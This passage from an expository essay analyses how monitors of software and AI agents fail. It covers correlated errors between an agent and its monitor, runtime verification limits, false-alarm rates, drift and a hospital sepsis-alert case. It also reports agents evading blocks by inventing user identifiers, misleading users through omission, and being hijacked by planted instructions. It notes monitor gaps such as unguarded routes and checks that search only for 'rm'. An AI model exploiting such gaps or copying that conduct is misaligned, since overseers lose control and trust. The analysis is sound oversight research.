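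Their own method is to restart the smallest component that seems faulty, then progressively larger parts of the system if that doesn't help, and finally to call a person. They cite an estimate that 80% of the application and hardware faults behind unplanned downtime are transient, so a restart clears them. The method monitors the system at three levels, from frequent, lightweight checks on individual processes to occasional tests of the whole service, such as sending a database a query and checking the answer. Because monitors can fail too, the monitoring, decision-making and repair programs check one another and restart any that stops. Candea and colleagues applied such restarts to Mercury, a satellite ground station that had by then operated for more than three years.

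Availability is a poor measure of unwanted behaviour because it counts hours of lost service, and an agent can delete the wrong files while still running. Restarts may not help much either. They work on transient faults because they return the software to a state its developers know well, but an agent that has misread an instruction may misread it again after a restart because the instruction hasn't changed.

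People are also slow. Fox notes in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* that 99.999% availability allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which is impossible to achieve if people have to take part in every operational decision. IBM's autonomic computing programme proposed leaving many of these decisions to software. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) attach a manager program to each component. The manager monitors the component, analyses what it finds, plans a response and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge about the system in all four steps.

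In one example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then combines the log files with a map of how the modules depend on each other, infers which module caused the faults, and sends a report to a developer. The system rolls back without waiting for the diagnosis, which is sensible when the old version is known to work.

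This was a plan for research. Kephart and Chess thought it would be virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones, and suggested running new components alongside older ones that people already trust.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Trusting one program to check another makes sense only if the two don't fail at the same time. Elektra's safety bag relies on this, and N-version programming, which Avizienis championed, depends on it completely. In this method, several teams separately write versions of the same program, the computer runs them all, and a vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two systems that already compared a pair of programs. If the programs disagreed, the Airbus A310 disconnected its automatic slat and flap control, and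 railway signals near Gothenburg turned red.

If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that such failures are independent, because they suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately.

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and it produced 241 true-or-false results along the way. They collected 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference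 program. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. To find out how many joint failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate the probability that no program fails on a given case (P₀) and the probability that exactly one does (P₁). The probability of a joint failure is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, which gives about 126 joint failures over a million cases, a tenth of the actual number.

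Some pairs were much worse than that. In the million cases, program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, even one joint failure would have been unlikely, but program 20 failed on all 323 cases where program 8 failed.

One of the shared mistakes was forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the mistake, because they had revised it after an earlier experiment.

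They cautioned that the result might not generalise, because it came from a single problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside university. Inexperience may not explain much of the result, however, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. They said that the students who wrote its programs had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment, they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one identical pair. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) answers that a count of identical faults doesn't measure how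 often programs fail together, because different faults can defeat two programs on the same input. It also cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programmers in that experiment followed a process close to the one the critics recommended, and their programs did not fail independently either.

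Joseph had a better objection, at least for monitors. Two programs can fail on the same case but give different wrong answers, and comparing the answers would then reveal the failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no usable output has still failed. That is true of a missile defence system, but a railway signal can turn red when its programs disagree. The objection is also much weaker here because each of the 241 results is either true or false, so two programs that get the same result wrong must agree. Recounting the votes result by result gave the same outcome as before.

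The reply also contains figures that are more favourable to N-version programming than the dispute might suggest. In a million cases, a single program failed about 700 times on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, as the theory assumed, the vote would have failed about once.

The gap matters most in aviation, where regulators want critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of running a single program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

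### When the checker resembles what it checks

AI coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, these programs produced 429 joint failures, while 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably help. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

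Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, because having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

Language models also share errors when they answer questions, which is closer to what a monitor does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are more accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human range comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough.

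Suppose an agent does something unwanted once in 1,000 steps, and its monitor missed 10% of the violations in a general test set. If the monitor's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, one unwanted act gets through every 10,000 steps. But a monitor that runs on the same model may well misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way as the agent. If it misses half of the agent's mistakes for this reason, five times as many get through, and the general test set would not reveal this. Recall measured on the particular agent's mistakes is therefore much more useful than recall measured on other examples.

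Developers can also directly measure how often two models make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and pairs up the answers of two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. A developer could do this for an agent and several candidate monitors, using questions about what a user has authorised.

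A model from another developer should reduce the overlap somewhat. A checker that does a different and simpler job, such as the acceptance test for sorting or the braking-distance check in Simplex, probably reduces it more. A fixed rule that blocks delete commands to one address doesn't interpret the user's words, so it can't repeat the agent's misreading of them. The rule can still fail if the people who wrote it overlooked something, such as a second address for the database.

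## What a monitor can decide from a stated rule

A monitor can apply a rule that blocks delete commands to one address by checking each command separately. Many useful rules depend on the order of events. For example, a company may want its coding agent to delete old tables, but only once there is a backup. Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that builds monitors for such rules. It treats a run of a system as a sequence of events, such as commands and their results, and expresses the rule as a logical formula or a state machine. The monitor reads the events in order and gives a verdict after each one.

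*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) contrasts runtime monitoring with model checking, which a team used on Remote Agent before its flight. Model checking requires a precise description of the system, whereas a runtime monitor examines only the current run and can treat the system as a black box. This difference matters for agents because nobody has a precise description of how a language model chooses its actions.

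### Three verdicts

Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which adds a few terms for time to ordinary logic. "Always" means at this step and every later one, and "eventually" means at this step or some later one. Both terms refer to the whole run, which may have no end, but a monitor has only the part that has happened so far.

Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A rule is violated if no possible continuation of the run obeys it, and satisfied if every possible continuation does. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet decided".

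A rule might say that an agent must never delete a table before the backup server confirms a backup of it. The monitor for this rule is a state machine with one state for each verdict. It starts in "not yet decided", then moves to "satisfied" if the confirmation comes first or "violated" if the deletion comes first. After that, its state never changes. Events other than a confirmation or deletion have no effect on it.

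| Step | First run | Verdict | Second run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the table | Not yet decided | Agent reads the table | Not yet decided |
| 2 | Agent starts a backup | Not yet decided | Agent starts a backup | Not yet decided |
| 3 | Agent deletes the table | Violated | Server confirms the backup | Satisfied |
| 4 | Server confirms the backup | Violated | Agent deletes the table | Satisfied |

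In the first run, the agent deletes the table while the backup is still in progress, and the later confirmation can't change the verdict. In the second run, the monitor can stop after step 3 because no later step can break the rule. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report steps 1 and 2 either as violations, which would be false alarms, or as satisfying the rule, which would be premature.

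The monitor correctly decides whether each run satisfies the rule, but the rule may not be the right one. In the second run, the agent could wait a year before deleting the table and the monitor would still accept the old backup. A backup stored with the live database, as at PocketOS, would also satisfy the rule, but the same deletion would erase it. A better rule would require a backup in separate storage that is newer than the last change to the table.

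A program can generate the state machine from the formula. The method Bauer and colleagues describe produces the smallest deterministic machine that can monitor the formula, although in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

### Rules that no finite run can settle

A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, every run that breaks the rule does so by some definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. The backup rule is a safety property, but many reasonable rules are not:

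| Rule | Can a finite run violate it? | Can a finite run satisfy it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends customer data to an outside address | Yes | No |
| The agent eventually runs the tests | No | Yes |
| The agent never deletes the table before the server confirms a backup | Yes | Yes |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every request gets an answer within 30 minutes | Yes | No |

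The rule that every request eventually gets an answer combines "always" and "eventually", and a monitor can never decide whether a system satisfies it. If a user has been waiting for three days, the answer may still come tomorrow, so the monitor can't report a violation. If the system has answered all 500 requests so far, it may still never answer the next one, so the monitor can't report that the rule is satisfied either. The same is true after any finite run, so the verdict stays at "not yet decided" whatever the system does.

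Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable if a run can never reach such a dead end. After any finite beginning, some continuation must still lead to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". All safety properties are monitorable, and so are rules like "the agent eventually runs the tests". This contradicts what Bauer and colleagues describe as a popular belief that monitoring suits only safety properties. A monitorable rule may still never get a verdict. For example, if the agent never touches the table and nobody backs it up, the backup rule stays undecided for the whole run.

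A display that lists only violations can mislead, because it will show no violations for a rule that no run could violate. Bauer and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier design, whose monitors did not distinguish runs that had satisfied the rule from runs that had reached a dead end.

Adding a deadline to the rule that every request must be answered lets a monitor detect violations. If the deadline is 30 minutes, the system violates the rule once that time passes without an answer, and no later answer can undo the violation. The monitor then needs a clock as well as a list of events, because a missing answer is not an event. A watchdog timer works on the same principle. Somebody has to choose the deadline, and adding it changes the rule, since an answer after 31 minutes would have satisfied the original version.

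### What a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it must decide from the steps so far and can do nothing but halt the program.

A monitor checks one run at a time, so the rule it enforces must apply to single runs. If the next step would make the run unacceptable, the monitor must halt the run before that step, even if a later step would put things right, because the program might end before reaching the later step. The monitor must also halt every unacceptable run after a finite number of steps. A rule that a monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

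One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A state machine with two states can enforce this rule, which would be useful for an agent that handles passwords. But the owner of the passwords wants them not to leak, which is a different rule. A message leaks a file if the message would have been different had the file been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. Schneider points out that monitors can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule. The stricter rule also stops harmless messages, so the monitor will produce some false positives by design.

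Such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. It cannot enforce the 30-minute deadline, for example, because halting a late agent does not produce the answer.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can hold actions back while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

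Suppose a program that does anything at all must eventually record an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this, because the program is in breach from its first action until the audit. An edit automaton can hold back the program's actions until it records the audit, so if it never does, none of them take effect. In the backup example, an edit automaton could hold a premature deletion, make the backup itself and then let the deletion through, whereas a monitor that can only halt would have to end the agent's whole job.

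Edit automata also have limits. If a program works with many files and always has at least one open, there may never be a moment when everything it has done so far is complete and the monitor can release it. Email is a more practical problem for agents, and a recovery block can't roll it back either. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't hold back a message, wait for the reply and then decide whether the program should have sent it.

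### Writing rules for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) brought this kind of enforcement to language-model agents. Its rules are written in a small language, and each has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a money transfer triggers a check on whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the software asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model re-examine its plan. The software applies the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

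Wang and colleagues tested runtime rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky requests covering 25 kinds of risk, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, and the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, which gives a precision of about 83%. Most of the unflagged programs did not contain the requested flaw. A household robot agent carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions before the rules were added, depending on the type of hazard, and none afterwards. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every breach of traffic law.

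Checking the rules took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds. This speed is an advantage over a monitor that has to call a second language model.

The results are weaker evidence about unforeseen risks, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests. They also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. These caught 87% of the risky programs, but some treated a configuration file as sensitive only if the examples had named it. For the robot, o1 turned the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. A newer model would probably write better rules, but somebody would still have to decide what such a vague guideline means.

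An exact verdict also depends on accurate facts. For example, a check for destructive commands may only search the agent's code for "rm", a command that deletes files on many systems. The monitor then applies its rule exactly, but a program that deletes files in another way will pass.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) examines what a monitor has to observe. Schneider had shown that several halting monitors working together enforce all their rules. In practice, monitors may use different rule languages and need different information, so Ferrando built AgenticRV, a system that lets such monitors control the same agent.

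The main experiment used a scripted workflow for handling computer incidents. One monitor used temporal logic to check that a repair followed a recent approval and a recent checkpoint (a saved state to return to). The other was an ordinary program that checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe requests. Ferrando chose the cases so that each monitor lacked information the other had, and no language model selected the actions. The experiment therefore shows that the combination works, but not how often it would help a real agent.

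In a second experiment, Ferrando removed information from the monitor. Without the incident numbers, the monitor let through a report about one incident because another incident had an approval. Without the record of approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. An agent's own statement that an action was approved does not count as an approval in this system.

Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions. If the rule is that an agent never requests an unapproved repair, the first such request permanently violates it, even if the monitor blocks the repair. A monitor that blocks actions whenever the rule is violated would block everything the agent does afterwards. AgenticRV can instead compare each new request with what has actually happened, so the agent can obtain approval and try again.

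Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents all violations if every action passes through it, it handles actions one at a time, it rejects every action that would break the rule, and any failure of the gate blocks the action. The proof is a stronger guarantee than any test result, but it does not cover an agent that finds an unguarded route to the database.

### Blocking an action and finishing a task

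An agent blocked from one unsafe action may try another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for users, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents found other unsafe methods, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

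The 5% figure also excludes tasks that the agent failed to finish, so the other 95% did not all end in harm. A monitor that blocked every action would be safe and still score zero. Even so, the study shows that a high rate of blocked actions can be a poor guide to what the user gets.

Replacing an unwanted action may work better than refusing it. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted tool call instead of a forbidden one, much as an edit automaton would. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Neither result is well established, as Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade for certainty because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

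In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) used rules mainly to tell the agent what to do next. They looked through failed runs for points where an agent had nearly solved a task and then lost the result. For instance, an agent would build a working server, check that it responded, and finish, but the server would shut down when the agent's session ended. When the agent tries to finish such a task, a rule tells it to relaunch the server separately and test it again. Another rule has the same form as the backup example. It stops the agent from changing a damaged database until it has made a copy.

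In the main experiment, an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Terra made two attempts at each of the 14 tasks that the rules covered:

| Condition | Successful attempts (of 28) |
|---|---|
| No rules | 11 (39%) |
| FIRE's rules | 17 (61%) |
| General advice to review the work, at the same moments | 10 (36%) |
| An instruction to verify the work, on every task | 11 (39%) |
| An instruction to reconsider the solution, on every task | 12 (43%) |

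The general advice served as a sham treatment, and its failure suggests that the content of the rules mattered, not just the interruption. But the sample is small, and the 25-point difference between the real rules and the sham has a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46 points and a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that agents followed the instructions is stronger. They showed the intended behaviour in 22 of 24 attempts with the real rules, and in at most 14 of 24 in any other condition.

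On 87 tasks from the same benchmark, the share that Terra solved twice in a row rose from 55.2% to 60.9%. The share rose from 64.4% to 73.6% for Sol, a stronger model, and from 50.6% to 54.0% for Luna, a weaker one.

Agarwal and Jain work at Failproof AI, so they have a commercial interest in these results. They fixed the rules and the analysis before the main experiment, which left less room to choose a flattering result. However, they derived the rules from failures on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. FIRE also aims to improve reliability rather than safety, and an agent trying to get around its limits might respond quite differently to instructions.

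### Acts that no formal rule describes

People usually state rules in ordinary language, and translating them into logic can introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Current models may well do much better, but if a rule is mistranslated, a monitor that reports no violations gives people false confidence that the system is following the rule.

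Some unwanted behaviour has no agreed formal rule that a monitor could check. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue that developers generally can't define violations precisely in systems built on neural networks and have to monitor substitutes. For example, a monitor can't check whether a program has diagnosed heart disease correctly, because nobody knows the right diagnosis when the program runs. It can check whether the patient's scan resembles the scans the program was trained on. An unusual scan is a reason for caution, but the program may read it correctly, and it may misread an ordinary one.

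It is even harder for a monitor to decide whether an agent has deceived a user. "The repair is finished" may be true, an honest mistake or a lie. The words are the same in each case, so the monitor would need to establish whether the repair is finished and what information the agent had. The agent may also mislead the user with true statements by leaving something out.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, propose a way for formal rules to cover part of this. They would accept a task as complete only on hard evidence, meaning evidence that a program can check without trusting the model's account. If an agent reports that its code passes the tests, the software runs the tests again. If the agent cites a court case, the software looks the case up. Ng and colleagues found documented checks of roughly this kind in only two of 12 public agent systems.

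Formal rules can fail silently. When o1's rules missed a sensitive file that was not in the examples, they triggered no alarm. Ng and colleagues are therefore too favourable to rules when they argue that, unlike trained behaviour, rules fail visibly, so people can see a violation and fix the rule within hours.

Hard evidence covers only the claims listed in advance. In the database case, the agent could pass every test and truthfully report that the repair is finished without ever mentioning the borrowed token. Whether that omission deceives the user depends on what the user already knows and would want to know. A monitor for such omissions has to judge by reading text, so its verdict can be wrong even when everyone agrees on the rule.

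## How rare misbehaviour limits what alarms can tell

A monitor that judges by reading text will sometimes be wrong, and when the behaviour it looks for is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of its alarms false. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain something unwanted. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of these. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 acceptable transcripts. Its precision is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or 0.9%, so a person checking the alarms has to read about 112 transcripts for each real case.

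The general formula uses the prevalence (P), the recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

Precision = (P × R) / (P × R + (1 − P) × F)

As the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer, the true alarms shrink in proportion, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all transcripts are acceptable anyway. The same monitor can therefore look excellent or almost useless:

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
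|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 111 |

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring prevalence when judging what an alarm means. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the formula to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day, including ten records from each of two intrusions. Even if the detector catches all 20 of those records, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

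Recall affects precision much less than the false positive rate does. In Axelsson's example, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. In the transcript example, perfect recall would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 1.8%.

### Why test results look better

Developers usually test monitors on test sets with plenty of bad cases, because a realistic set would contain too few to measure recall. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were bad, and no evaluation varied that share.

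Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on sessions in which an attacker had planted instructions in the material an agent read. One detector, a simple statistical model that used features such as session length and the agent's choice of tools, had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can't reveal this problem. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, the detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one.

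The precision also depended on which acceptable sessions were in the test. It was 11.7% when they were all ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. A company whose engineers often do unusual but legitimate work would probably see precision closer to 3.9%.

A better detector helps, but most of its alarms can still be false when attacks are rare. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked sessions in one benchmark and 3.8% of the harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if attacks affect 2% of sessions, 32% of the flagged sessions would be hijacked. If attacks affect one session in 10,000, as in the transcript example, the same detection rates give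 0.2%.

Some newer benchmarks account for this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a chosen, realistic prevalence instead of the prevalence in its test set. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold from its scores on harmless sessions, which fixes the false positive rate however rare misuse is. It also points out that a monitor that uses only a few different scores may be unable to reach a low false positive rate. If such a monitor gives its top score to 1% of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 1% of them.

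It also matters whether a rate applies to actions or to whole sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 26% of harmless sessions with 300 actions.

### Adding a second stage

Low precision is tolerable when the next check takes few resources, as in a cascade. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, makes errors independently of it, and reads only the roughly 10,090 transcripts it flagged. The second monitor keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 100 of the 10,000 false ones, which raises precision to about 45%. Because it reads only about 1% of all transcripts, it can use far more computation on each.

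Recall falls to 81% because the second stage discards nine real cases and never receives the ten that the first stage missed. A third stage of the same kind would raise precision to about 99% and reduce recall to 73%. In Claude Code's two-stage monitor, the second stage likewise removes most of the false alarms but lets more overreaching actions through.

The improvement in precision depends on the two monitors raising different false alarms. If the second monitor also flags 30% of the transcripts that the first wrongly flagged, about 3,000 false alarms remain and precision is only 2.6%. Recall, however, is higher when the two monitors miss the same cases. If the second monitor would miss only the ten cases that the first already missed, it keeps all 90 true alarms and recall stays at 90%. If it also repeats every false alarm, precision doesn't change either.

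Separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and monitors may well share false alarms in the same way, because some harmless transcripts look bad. Three of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary sessions. This is fairly weak evidence about cascades, because the three detectors used some of the same information. A developer can get better evidence by testing the second stage on the first stage's false alarms. The second stage's false positive rate on a general test set could be much lower than its rate on those false alarms.

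### Estimating how many cases a monitor missed

Counting true and false alarms gives a monitor's precision but not its recall, since nobody has looked at the transcripts it did not flag. Usually, people read a random sample of those transcripts to solve this. Large social networks use similar samples to estimate how much harmful content their users see.

Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of a million unflagged transcripts and find four bad ones. Each represents 20 in the full million, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 80. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only four cases. Finding four is plausible if samples of this size contain, on average, between about 1.1 and 10.2 bad transcripts. Multiplying by 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 205 for the total.

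Finding no bad transcripts in a sample would not show that there are none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have not yet seen. If none has occurred in n patients, and n is over 30, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/n. For 50,000 transcripts with no bad ones, the limit is 0.006%, or about 60 per million. The rule works because, if the true rate were 60 per million, the sample would contain three bad transcripts on average, and the chance of drawing none would be about 5%. Statistical guidance from the University of York uses a 2.5% chance instead, which raises the limit to about 74 per million.

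These limits are wider than a company would want. The single-stage monitor in the example missed ten cases, and a 5% sample would contain none of them about 60% of the time. The company could then conclude only that the monitor had caught 90 cases and missed at most about 60, so its recall could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. To lower the upper limit on missed cases to ten, reviewers would have to read more than a quarter of a million transcripts without finding any misbehaviour.

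The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the four they found imply 160 missed cases. A language model could read a much larger sample, but it might overlook the same cases as the monitor.

### Noticing a change over time

A company that doesn't know how many flags are true can still watch for changes in the total, but daily counts are noisy. If flags arrive at random at an average of ten a day, an alarm set at 14 would go off about once a week even when the average hasn't changed. A much higher limit would be slow to detect a modest but lasting rise.

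The CUSUM method, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses over several days:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of flags on day t, and k is a reference level, usually set about halfway between the normal level and the level worth detecting. The running total S can't fall below zero, so quiet months don't hide a later rise. The method raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

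If k = 12 and h = 10, a day with ten flags contributes 10 − 12 = −2, so S stays at zero as long as the count stays at ten. If the count rises to 14 a day, S grows by two each day and first exceeds h on the sixth day, when it reaches 12. Setting h to 20 would make chance alarms rarer but delay this one until the eleventh day. A rise from ten to 11 flags a day would probably go unnoticed for a long time, because 11 is still below k.

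CUSUM can detect a change but not its cause. The agents may be behaving worse or just doing more work, or the monitor may have become less accurate.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or surroundings after its developers have tested it, and it can make a monitor less accurate even if nobody has changed the monitor. New tools are an obvious source of drift for agents. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from detectors trained to use them. One detector's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% when every name was hidden, partly because its training had included no unknown tools. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

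If operators respond to a flood of alarms by raising the threshold until the number returns to normal, the steady count can hide a serious loss of recall. In a related test, the researchers applied detectors to a field of work absent from their training data and reset the thresholds to produce the usual alert rate. Recall fell to between 12% and 27% for the detector that had performed worst when tool names were hidden.

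AlignmentCheck did much better than trained detectors on unfamiliar material, perhaps because it relies on a language model's general knowledge. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on a benchmark where detectors trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance. But Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on the benchmark used in this test, so the figure may overstate its performance.

### The Epic sepsis model

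Hospitals have longer experience with an automated sepsis alarm that is widely used and that outsiders can check. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so its precision was about 12%. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received timely antibiotics. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

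In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, traces this gap to the definition of sepsis. Drift does not explain most of it. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. In a monitor of agents, this would be called a fault in the specification, and a test using the same specification could not reveal it.

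The pandemic then provided a case of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the week three weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, the share would have risen to about 14%. The remaining patients were sicker, which may account for the rest of the rise. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were false.

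Between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The CUSUM rule with k = 12 and h = 10, applied to the weekly percentages from all 24 hospitals, would have raised an alarm at about the same time. The rule would therefore have added little to the nurses' complaints when the change was this large. It is more useful when changes are slow, or when no one works closely enough with the alerts to complain.

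Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune the new model to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It beat the old version in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. But at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its precision was only 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

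Two of the sites show the effect of prevalence clearly:

| | Oregon Health & Science University | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 4% |
| Precision | 26% | 20% |

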